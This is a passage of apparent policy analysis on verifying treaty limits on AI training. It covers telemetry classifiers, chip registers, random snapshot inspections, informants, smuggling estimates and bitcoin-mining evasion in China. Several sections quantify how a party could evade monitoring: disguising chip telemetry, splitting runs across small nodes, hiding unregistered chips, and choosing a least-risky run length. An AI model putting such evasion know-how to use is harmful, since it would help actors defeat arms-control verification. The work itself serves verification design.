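Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already provide are enough to detect training. They recorded nine values every second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of these reveals the customer's model or data. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised what the chip was doing. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts each half-minute of readings into training or not training.

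The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty, so on a monitored chip, the classifier itself adds almost nothing to detection lag.

The more demanding test was a contest over five rounds. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, measured how many got past the existing classifier, and then trained it on them. It recognized every disguise that it had been trained on. To estimate how it would handle a new one, they also trained versions that had seen all the other disguises but not the one in question:

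| Type of disguise | Recognized when first tried | Recognized by a version trained only on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
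| Exploiting full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The results for several chips matter most to a verifier, since nobody can train a large model on one chip. Chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns, which are harder to disguise than the behavior of a single chip. The bottom row is a reason to keep the classifier secret and update it often, because a new disguise can work well until the verifier has an example of it, and a real verifier might not get one for months.

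There is also a physical reason to expect the verifier to keep an advantage. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because the chip must also work out how to change each parameter. A party can hide this by mixing in a lot of other work, but that slows the run. If its chips spend only a tenth of their time on training, the run needs ten times as many chips or takes ten times as long. Rahman and Tajdari also found that some disguises used extra electricity outside the AI chip, which they detected by measuring the whole computer's power at the wall socket.

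A false alarm rate of 3.1% would still be a problem on a large cloud. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were hidden training, the classifier would catch 99 of them but also flag about 3,000 innocent jobs. Combining readings over days should reduce the errors, though some kinds of legitimate work may look like training every time. The classifier also cannot distinguish legal training from prohibited training. A university adjusting a small model and a state working on one segment of a prohibited run are both training, so providers would still have to add up the operations and identify the customer.

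The experiments used single machines with at most eight Nvidia chips and totaled only 117 chip-hours. Forbidden runs would use hundreds or thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to stay recognizable at that scale because it requires so much communication, but they have not tested this. They also have not tested disguises that rewrite a chip's low-level software, or chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

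The results apply most directly to customers who rent chips, because the cloud provider controls the machine and can trust the readings. An owner could send false readings. Seferis and Fist's method has the same weakness, since it relies on records from a provider that isn't taking part in the violation. Rahman and Tajdari say that to monitor an owner, inspectors would need a chip with protected sensors, a secure way to sign and send the readings, and a guarantee that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building comparable safeguards into AI hardware would take two to four years. Until then, inspectors would have to install their own equipment or stay on site, which they can do only where they know the chips are.

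## Registers and random checks that count total computing

With a register of every AI chip's owner and location, inspectors would know where to go and could examine chips at random. If each chip keeps a record of its work, the chance that random checks catch a prohibited run depends on how many chip-months the run uses, which stretching doesn't change. But these checks can't find unregistered chips, and the longer a party is willing to train, the fewer unregistered chips it needs.

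### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such checks could work. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip and save a snapshot of the model weights (parameters) in its memory. Each chip in a large run holds only some of the weights. The owner would keep the snapshot, and the chip would store a hash, a short code calculated from it, so that inspectors could tell if the owner later altered the snapshot. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

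Inspectors would pick chips at random from the register and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would check each serial number to confirm that the owner still had the registered chip, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit calls for physical inspection, not just remote readings, because a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most ways of doing this damage the chip, and an inspector would probably notice.

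For each snapshot, the owner would have to supply a training transcript containing the training data in order, the run's settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would repeat selected parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the owner's checkpoints. A genuine transcript would show how much computation had gone into the model, and failure to produce one would itself be evidence of a violation. Shavit also proposes that every run start from random weights that inspectors could regenerate, so that a developer couldn't disguise one long run as several short ones by presenting the middle of it as the start of a new run.

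The last part of the design is a register of chips. Governments would monitor the factories that can make chips advanced enough for efficient training, follow each chip to its buyer, and record later sales and losses. In 2023, there were fewer than two dozen such factories in the world.

The transcripts are the least developed part. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking them, and a state might spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on the run. Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem but notes that inspectors could keep their tests secret, so a forger wouldn't know what to prepare for. Shavit also knew of no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so he would have exempted some chips from snapshots. Classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's might shrink that exemption.

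### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives this formula for the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of detection |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| C | Number of chips that inspectors sample from |
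| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period in days |

The run needs H / (a × T) chips, so H / (a × T × C) is the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part. The probability that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−f × T_m), which is 95% for 30-day periods with one snapshot every ten days on average. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed over the whole run, and the final factor divides them among the monitoring periods.

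If the party doubles the length of the run, T, each inspection is half as likely to succeed, but inspectors have twice as many periods in which to inspect. The two effects nearly cancel, so inspectors need about the same number of checks per year however long the run is.

Detecting larger runs takes fewer checks. Shavit calculates that if 10 million H100s were working at full speed, inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP, and about 77,000 a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the chips were three times as fast, a party could do the smaller run with a third as many chips, and inspectors would have to check 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

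These figures apply only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. MIRI's approval rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, would largely avoid this problem, since nearly every snapshot from an unapproved run of 10^24 FLOP would be evidence.

### Why stretching leaves the risk unchanged

A simpler model shows the effect on detection lag. Suppose inspectors have the same chance, q, of checking any registered chip in a given month, and that checking a chip used in the run always exposes it. One chip escapes for one month with probability 1 − q. For N chips over T months,

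chance of escape = (1 − q)^(N × T)

The 10^26 FLOP run takes N × T = 96,000 chip-months at any speed. If q is one in 100,000, inspectors can expect an average of 0.96 hits over the run, with a 62% chance of at least one.

| | 29,200 chips, 100 days | 8,000 chips, 1 year | 4,000 chips, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection per month | 25% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Average wait for detection | 3.4 months | 12.5 months | 25 months |
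| Average wait as a share of the run | 104% | 104% | 104% |
| Chance of detection before the run ends | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The first row is the hazard rate, the chance per month of detecting a run that is still undetected. It is about q × N, so the average wait for detection is about 1 / (q × N) months. Halving the number of chips, N, doubles both the wait and the length of the run. The party is therefore no more likely to finish before it is detected, but other states wait longer for evidence.

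A rate of one in 100,000 is very low, amounting to only 100 checks a month on a register of 10 million chips. About 240 a month would raise the chance of detection to 90%, and 480 would give a 90% chance by the halfway point, when the party would still lose much of its work if the run were stopped. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 960 chip-months, so a 90% chance of detection by the end would take 24,000 checks a month and almost 300 inspectors at Shavit's rate. Random checks therefore remain feasible even at MIRI's limit, though they require about 100 times as many checks.

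In Shavit's more exact model, stretching a run has a tiny advantage. If inspectors have set their sampling rate to catch a run with 90% probability, stretching the run to as much as 100 times its original length reduces that probability by less than a twentieth. The reduction is largest when the original run would have used a large share of all registered chips.

### Splitting and pausing on registered chips

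Splitting a run across many sites makes random checks more likely to catch it, because the wasted computation adds chip-months. For Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run on 34 small nodes, checking one in 100,000 chip-months gives a 23% chance of detection, compared with 9% in one data center. The 4,706-node network would use about 1.8 million chip-months, so inspectors could expect 18 hits at the same rate.

This works only if the register covers individual chips, without MIRI's exemption for small clusters. Shavit would register nearly all data-center chips and exempt only the few that individuals buy. Shavit also warns that a state could divide a run among several companies, so that each used only a small share of its chips for the run, and proposes sampling from all companies as though they were one owner.

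Moving the work between chips also leaves more evidence. Suppose a party replaces 1,000 chips running for 30 days with 10,000 chips running for three days each. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 2,600 chips would hold evidence afterward instead of 950. Shavit proves that using more chips for less time each never lowers the chance that a later inspection finds a snapshot. Pausing doesn't help either, because the hashes stay on the chips, and an inspection in September could still find evidence of a prohibited run in March.

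### Chips missing from the register

These calculations assume that the party uses registered chips. A party that has enough unregistered chips would use only those, and the expected number of hits would then be zero at any check rate. Shavit acknowledges that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The number of chips missing from the register therefore determines the largest run that random checks can't detect.

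Stretching a run reduces the number of chips that must be missing from the register. If the world has 10 million chips, finishing the 10^26 run in 100 days takes 29,200 missing chips, or 0.29% of the total. Finishing it in two years takes 4,000, or 0.04%. A register that is 99.9% complete would prevent the 100-day run but not the two-year one.

A party could also register chips and then move them to a secret site. Even a simple inventory would help detect this, because inspectors who asked to see a diverted chip would find it missing, whether or not it had special firmware. The risk of detection would grow with every month the chip was away, including time spent setting up the site or pausing the run.

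An owner could easily explain a missing chip by claiming it broke. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama run, 10 million chips would have about 1.75 million hardware failures a year. If only one failure in a hundred ruined a chip, owners would legitimately scrap 17,500 a year, and a few thousand false reports might not stand out. Inspectors would need to collect the broken chips or watch owners destroy them.

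Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways to verify where chips are: physical inspections and remote checks. Inspections could start immediately but require access to the data centers. In one remote method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. That may be enough to show that a chip has left a country, but not to identify the building it is in. If the server repeated the test daily, a diverted chip would stop replying or give a suspicious reply within a day, and inspectors could investigate before training had started. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else, so remote checks would still need occasional physical inspections.

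### What exists in 2026

No international register of AI chips exists. The nearest equivalent is the records that chip makers and governments keep to enforce American export controls, which have large gaps. According to FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, US Commerce Department guidance didn't mention any new duty for chip producers to check that their orders weren't going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The guidance also let firms that had bought controlled hardware without a license keep using it until further notice.

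Public data can't fill the gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 systems from public sources and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of existing systems. The think tank IFP has recommended that the US government build a fully verifiable data center, fund research on verification and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without other countries' cooperation. These would be early steps toward the kind of system Shavit described.

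Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how many chips a register might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

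A treaty could do better, since China would help compile the register instead of buying chips in defiance of it. But the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 300 times what the two-year run needs. If inspectors didn't know the true total, China could declare most of its smuggled chips, hide a few thousand, and still appear to have declared them all.

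### How many chips a state could hide

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would find existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC would help trace the rest. The countries would then move the chips to sites that both could inspect and send newly made chips there directly.

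The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort could still acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its own part well. It covers the hidden stock when the agreement begins, before the verifier has had any chance to find it in use. Alexander's summary uses 1.5%, just above this range.

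In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the secret project has about 500,000, while the group's median estimate was once 1.5 million. Even 200,000 could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks without stretching it.

Running the chips unnoticed would be harder than acquiring them. 200,000 H100s draw about 260 megawatts, so China would have to divide them among at least 26 sites to stay below the 10-megawatt limit tested for satellite detection. It could also leave most of them in storage, because the worked example needs only 4,000 running at a time, a fiftieth of the smallest hidden stock in the range.

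The project is nevertheless fairly optimistic because it considers whether a secret effort could overtake everyone else, which depends on the effort's share of world computing. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the project's behalf says that the secret effort would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the agreement. It gives the effort about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. But for a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size, even 0.1% of the world's chips is far too many to leave hidden, because the absolute number matters.

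A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project never won, because the agreement would slow the United States down. Commenters on the group's announcement argue that a much more efficient training method could make a small hidden stock of chips dangerous. The group replies that the plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but a sudden breakthrough would still help whoever had unmonitored chips.

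Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. The project itself estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's objection applies directly to the diversion estimate, which depends on a year of competent American enforcement before the agreement starts. The smuggling figures suggest that current enforcement is well short of that.

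Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* focuses more on the danger from chips that countries have declared. Plan A lets legal computing capacity keep growing, and Forethought warns that a party that secretly used its share for forbidden research could have superintelligence within a week. A complete register wouldn't prevent this. Random checks would also work poorly for such a short run, because at Shavit's snapshot rate about half the chips would save no evidence during the week.

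## People, purchases and intelligence

A party with unregistered chips still has to buy them, house them and employ people who know what they are for. This leaves evidence that a verifier can find without a chip register, even if the site is too small for satellites to detect. Some of this evidence builds up with each month of operation, and some depends more on the number of sites or the amount spent.

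### Informants and defectors

OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues, who counted the names, point out that the lists probably omit others who could report a violation, such as construction and maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. A secret project that copied published methods could need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential informants, though people would probably still lead the project and maintain the hardware.

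Stretching a run reduces the number of technicians it needs but not the number of researchers and managers. In an invented example, a project needs 50 researchers and managers whatever the size of its site, plus one technician for every 500 chips. The 100-day version of the earlier 10^26 FLOP run would employ 108 people and the two-year version 58, but the two-year version would take about 1,400 person-months of work, compared with 360. If everyone is equally likely to talk in any given month, the expected number of leaks is about four times higher for the two-year version, but random checks on chips are equally likely to catch either. Staff turnover adds to the risk, because each replacement is another person who knows. The monthly risk may still fall over time, since the people most inclined to report would probably do so early.

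Splitting a run requires people to install and repair hardware in many places, and Rahman regards each of these people as a potential informant. A technician who looks after one small node may not know what it is for. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of their employer's declarations that cover their own work. A technician who had serviced chips missing from the declaration could then report the omission without knowing anything about the model.

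The number of witnesses who would come forward is hard to estimate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 people sampled at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% had reported for apparently moral reasons, and only 13% had reported anonymously. Four received death threats. But the sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show what share of witnesses report. Moral motives may also help a verifier less if staff believe the secret project protects their country.

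Rewards for informants work best against companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' funds. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A state with a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine that could fund a reward, so other governments would have to provide the money. They could also offer asylum to defectors.

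Informants inside a state project also need a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues propose that a treaty require each country to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office secured by the verifier. All visits would last equally long, so nobody could tell who had reported something. But they consider the reliability of informant programs unclear, because a state could confine the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group.

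### Purchases and payments

The amount of evidence in purchasing records depends mainly on how much a party buys. The site for the two-year version of the 10^26 FLOP run costs about a seventh as much as the one for the 100-day version, so stretching the run removes most of this evidence. Most of the spending comes before training starts, so an alert verifier might discover the project before the run begins. A longer run adds few new records beyond those for wages, repairs and electricity, but it gives investigators more time to follow old ones.

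Splitting a run takes more chips, so it leaves a larger financial trail. Rahman thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be easy to detect if a private organization made them in a market economy. Banks already look for suspicious payments. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

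A few thousand chips are harder to notice. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The two-year run would need fewer than one in a thousand of the 4.5 million untraced chips.

Financial evidence is weaker against a state, which can pay through its own banks or buy abroad through shell companies. Foreign investigators would have to rely more on customs records, which might show that a country had imported more chips than its declared sites could use. The US State Department already checks some foreign buyers of American military equipment before and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI hardware. These checks would miss chips that a state made itself or had owned for years.

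### Inspections and spying

A longer run gives the verifier time for more challenge inspections, but their number grows slowly. As a precedent, Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, inspectors could visit five sites during the 100-day run and 36 during the two-year run. If they chose at random from 1,325 data centers, the low estimate for sites above 1 MW, 36 visits would have less than a 3% chance of including the right one. If other evidence had narrowed the list to 100 sites, the chance would be 36%. Inspections are therefore much better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site without leads.

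Splitting a run gives inspectors more sites to find, but a node with 16 chips would not be on any list of large data centers. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden sites as only a supplement to other methods, partly because training can now run across many small clusters.

A government can compel a company on its own territory to admit inspectors, but foreign inspectors need the state's consent. Other countries could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, which Baker and colleagues say is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. Even so, a party might be able to finish its run or move a checkpoint during a few weeks of argument over access.

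Spying doesn't require a state's consent, so it is especially important when the state is uncooperative. Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers. They are more likely to discover a run that lasts longer or uses more sites, because it involves more people and more communication. The amount spent matters less, unless agencies also track payments. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But other countries can't easily check secret intelligence, and the agency that collected it may not want to reveal its sources. A treaty organization could therefore have a longer detection lag than the country that first discovered the run.

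*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs were, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests that agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research. They could also run sting operations, in which agents posing as members of a secret project catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to rent to it. That could stop a project before training began.

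There are no good estimates of how often such methods would succeed. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the team behind the AI 2040 scenario, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### Whether one node exposes the rest

Splitting a run across more sites makes the verifier more likely to find at least one. Suppose the verifier has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of finding any given site. Over two years, it would have a 2.4% chance of finding a single site, and a 56% chance of finding at least one of the 34 nodes in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP network. The real difference is probably smaller, because a node with 16 chips attracts less attention than a site with a few hundred.

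The first node inspectors find is most useful if it leads them to the others. Nodes in the same run exchange updates, and they may share suppliers or technicians. Rahman expects that inspecting even one node could expose the wider operation. However, the link may be hard to prove, and Rahman warns that a party could make its connections difficult to trace. Invoices and interviews with staff might then be better leads than internet traffic.

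A 34-node run could continue after losing some nodes, because newer training methods don't wait for missing nodes and each node holds a full copy of the model. If inspectors closed one node halfway through a 740-day run, the others could finish it about 11 days late. If they closed ten, it would finish about five months late. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. But waiting to find the remaining nodes lets training continue, while acting early warns the party that someone is looking. The choice is easier for a two-node run, because closing either node halves the computing power.

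### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rates six ways of preventing or detecting distributed training, along with the burden each would place on everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
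| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgment, not measurements. No one has documented a covert training run that could be used to test them.

Informant programs get a low rating against states because a program run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. The visits that Baker and colleagues propose could improve on that, but only if the suspected state let the right people attend. The medium rating for challenge inspections against states seems generous unless refusing entry has serious consequences. Rahman recommends financial investigations and spying but omits both from the table. Rahman also thinks no single method would defeat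 a determined state.

### The choice between a slow run and a fast one

A long run gives informants and intelligence agencies more time, while a fast one needs more money, sites and staff. The table compares these opposing pressures, which Rahman describes, for two ways of reaching 10^24 FLOP with small nodes. It assumes that either version needs a core team of 20 people, which is an invented figure:

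| | 2 nodes for 740 days | 9 nodes for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips to buy | 32 | 144 |
| Hardware cost | $1.6 million | $7 million |
| Site-months | 49 | 54 |
| Person-months for the core team | 490 | 120 |
| Challenge inspections, at 18 a year | 36 | 9 |

The slow and fast runs use almost the same number of site-months, so a method with a fixed monthly chance of finding each site is almost equally likely to detect either. The slow run exposes the core team for four times as long, and the fast one requires more than four times as many chips. A state that can hide its purchases but fears defectors therefore has reason to hurry, while a company with a few trusted employees but closely watched accounts has reason to go slowly.

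Rahman still expects some evaders to choose long runs. A party with a fixed number of hidden chips may have no other way to train a very large model. Rahman adds that even if the risk of detection pushed evaders toward six-month runs, they could far exceed the proposed limits. Better informant programs might therefore make secret models smaller without preventing secret training altogether.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

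The best evidence on large-scale hidden computing comes from bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers compete to earn bitcoin by solving puzzles. China had roughly 65% to 75% of the world's mining at its peak, according to CNBC. In 2021 the government set out to eliminate it, and Sichuan province cut off electricity to its mines that June. An enforcement campaign in other regions encouraged citizens to report illegal mines, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

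Reported figures from the summer of 2021 wrongly suggested that China's ban had ended bitcoin mining there. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts China's reported share at zero in July and August 2021, 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many probably never stopped, but used foreign internet connections to hide their location and later grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

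Many miners survived by staying small. One in Sichuan told CNBC in December 2021 that they had spread 1,000 machines across the country so that no site stood out on the electrical grid. The miner ran another 5,000 on hydropower, at sites of 12 and 8 MW. An expert told CNBC that medium-sized miners did worst, because their electricity use was easy to pick out and they couldn't recover their costs by selling the machines. Local loyalty also helped the Sichuan miner. When officials asked a power plant about suspicious activity linked to the miner, the plant's owner covered for them, and the miner shut down for a few days and then resumed.

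The Block reported that the authorities searched for unusual electricity use, but they also had a more precise method. Miners usually connect to pools, online services that combine the work of many machines. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators could trace these connections to physical locations and then to electricity accounts. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. The reported electricity use was 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's demand. If that figure covers all the addresses, each used an average of 2.4 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image.

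In Zhejiang province, investigators screened 4,699 suspicious addresses for misuse of public resources and picked out 184, according to CoinDesk (2021). But much of the mining continued. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 estimated in November 2021 that an average of 109,000 mining addresses were active each day. The electricity use reported in Jiangsu averages 11 MW, about half the combined capacity of the Sichuan miner's two hydropower sites.

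The ban was still officially in force in November 2025, when a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share at 14% by one estimate and 15% to 20% by another. The report also described signs that officials were softening toward digital currencies, so these later figures partly reflect weaker enforcement. The activity in late 2021 is more relevant to a verifier because it continued during an active crackdown.

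A treaty verifier could have a harder task. China's government was the enforcer, with authority over the electricity companies, telecommunications networks and police. A state secretly training a model could use those same powers to protect the project. On the other hand, the survival of many miners doesn't show that any particular miner was likely to escape for two years. The national total could stay high if new miners replaced those the authorities caught.

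Miners also need no coordination between sites, so closing one mine doesn't slow the others. Training nodes have to keep exchanging updates, which might let investigators trace one node from another. But mining may be easier to trace in another way, because mining pools are known services with many customers, and investigators could look for connections to them. A secret training run could use only its own machines, so investigators would have no such service to start from.

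## Calculating the tradeoff between intensity and exposure

A party that stretches a training run can use a smaller site, which is harder to detect, but has to keep it hidden for longer. Whether stretching helps overall depends mainly on how quickly a site's visibility falls as the site shrinks. The short formula below illustrates when stretching helps. It is not a published result, and all its detection rates are assumptions.

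### A hazard with two parts

If a run needs c chip-months and the party takes T months, it needs N = c / T chips. Each month the run faces a hazard of

h = h0 + a × N^β

The first part, h0, is the risk a site carries whatever its size, such as the risk that a core researcher decides to talk. The second part rises with the site's size, and β describes how sharply. If the party halves the number of chips, the second part falls by half when β is 1, by three-quarters when β is 2, and by only 29% when β is 0.5.

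The hazard acts continuously. During a very short time dt, the run escapes detection with probability 1 − h × dt, and multiplying these probabilities together over T months gives e^(−h × T). So

chance of detection before completion = 1 − e^(−Λ)

Λ = h × T = h0 × T + a × c^β × T^(1−β)

The background term, h0 × T, always grows with the length of the run. The size term also grows if β is below 1, stays the same if β is 1, and shrinks only if β is above 1. Stretching the run therefore increases the risk of detection when β is 1 or less. Random checks on registered chips are an example of β = 1, since the expected number of hits is the same at any speed.

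When β is above 1, the least risky length is the point where another month adds as much background risk as it removes from the size term. The derivative of Λ with respect to T is then zero:

h0 − (β − 1) × a × c^β × T^(−β) = 0

T_best = c × [(β − 1) × a / h0]^(1/β)

### Results for the 10^26 FLOP run

The earlier 10^26 FLOP run needs 96,000 chip-months. Suppose h0 is 1% a month, and a is set so that the 29,200 chips of the 100-day version add another 20% a month. Because the hazard is continuous, a total of 21% a month means a 19% chance of detection in any one month. The median in the table is ln 2 / h, the time by which the verifier would have a 50% chance of finding the run if it never ended.

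| | 29,200 chips, 100 days | 8,000 chips, 12 months | 4,000 chips, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per month, β = 2 | 21% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Chance of detection before completion, β = 2 | 50% | 26% | 28% |
| Median time to detection, β = 2 | 3.3 months | 28 months | 50 months |
| Hazard per month, β = 1 | 21% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Chance of detection before completion, β = 1 | 50% | 54% | 59% |
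| Median time to detection, β = 1 | 3.3 months | 11 months | 18.5 months |

With β = 2, extending the run from 100 days to a year cuts the hazard to about an eighth and nearly halves the risk of detection. A second year doesn't reduce the risk further, because most of the remaining hazard is background risk. The least risky length is about 15 months, with a 25% chance of detection, but any length between 10 and 21 months keeps the risk within two percentage points of that minimum. A party could choose a length in that range to suit its supply of chips at almost no extra risk, so a verifier can't use the model to predict how long a run will be.

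The 12-month and 24-month runs have nearly the same chance of detection when β = 2, but the median time to detection is almost twice as long for the 24-month run.

The least risky number of chips, c / T_best, does not depend on the size of the run, so a party with a bigger run would use the same number of chips for longer. With β = 2, it is about 6,500 H100s, which draw 8.5 MW. The two parts of the hazard are equal at that number.

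Changing β alters the results considerably:

| β | Detection before completion, 12 months | Detection before completion, 24 months | Least risky length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | As short as possible |
| 1 | 54% | 59% | As short as possible |
| 1.5 | 37% | 38% | 15 months |
| 2 | 26% | 28% | 15 months |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 11 months |

The background hazard matters just as much. These figures keep β at 2:

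| Background hazard per month | Least risky length | Chance of detection at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33 months | 12% |
| 1% | 15 months | 25% |
| 3% | 8.5 months | 40% |
| 5% | 6.6 months | 48% |

If better informant programs raised the background hazard from 1% to 3%, the least risky plan would use about 11,300 chips instead of 6,500. That site would draw 15 MW, above the 10 MW limit tested for satellites. Informants can therefore make satellites more useful even if they never report this run. If the background hazard were below about 0.4%, the least risky run would be longer than Rahman's two-year limit, and obsolescence would determine when the party stopped.

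### Which methods have a high β

No one has measured β, but it can be roughly inferred from how a detection method works. Detecting cooling equipment by satellite has a high β around the cluster size where that equipment changes, because using slightly fewer chips can remove most of the evidence. Methods that rely on people's reports or track individual chips probably have a low β. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from owner to owner, to work even if a developer uses relatively small clusters.

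For sensors on aircraft or vehicles, a signal such as heat or radio noise weakens with the square of the distance, so a site with a quarter of the chips is noticeable from half as far away. An aircraft would then search a strip half as wide on each pass, so cutting the number of chips by three-quarters halves the hazard, which corresponds to β = 0.5. Shrinking a site would therefore hide it less from an aircraft than from a satellite, which always looks from about the same distance. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aerial surveillance requires access to a country's airspace, and a state with something to hide can refuse it.

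A real verifier would use several methods at once, and if they work independently, their hazards add up. Suppose that half of the 20% a month comes from methods with β = 1 and half from methods with β = 2. The least risky length is then 10 months, with a 42% chance of detection, only a little below the 50% for the 100-day run. The methods with β = 1 would by themselves give a 28% chance of detection at any length, so stretching can't bring the total below 28%, however much the other methods weaken.

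### Adding sites

Now suppose the party divides its N chips equally among K sites. Each site has N / K chips, so the size hazard for all of them together is

K × a × (N / K)^β = a × N^β × K^(1−β)

A term b × K represents the added risk from technicians and inspections at each site. The total becomes

Λ = T × [h0 + b × K + a × N^β × K^(1−β)]

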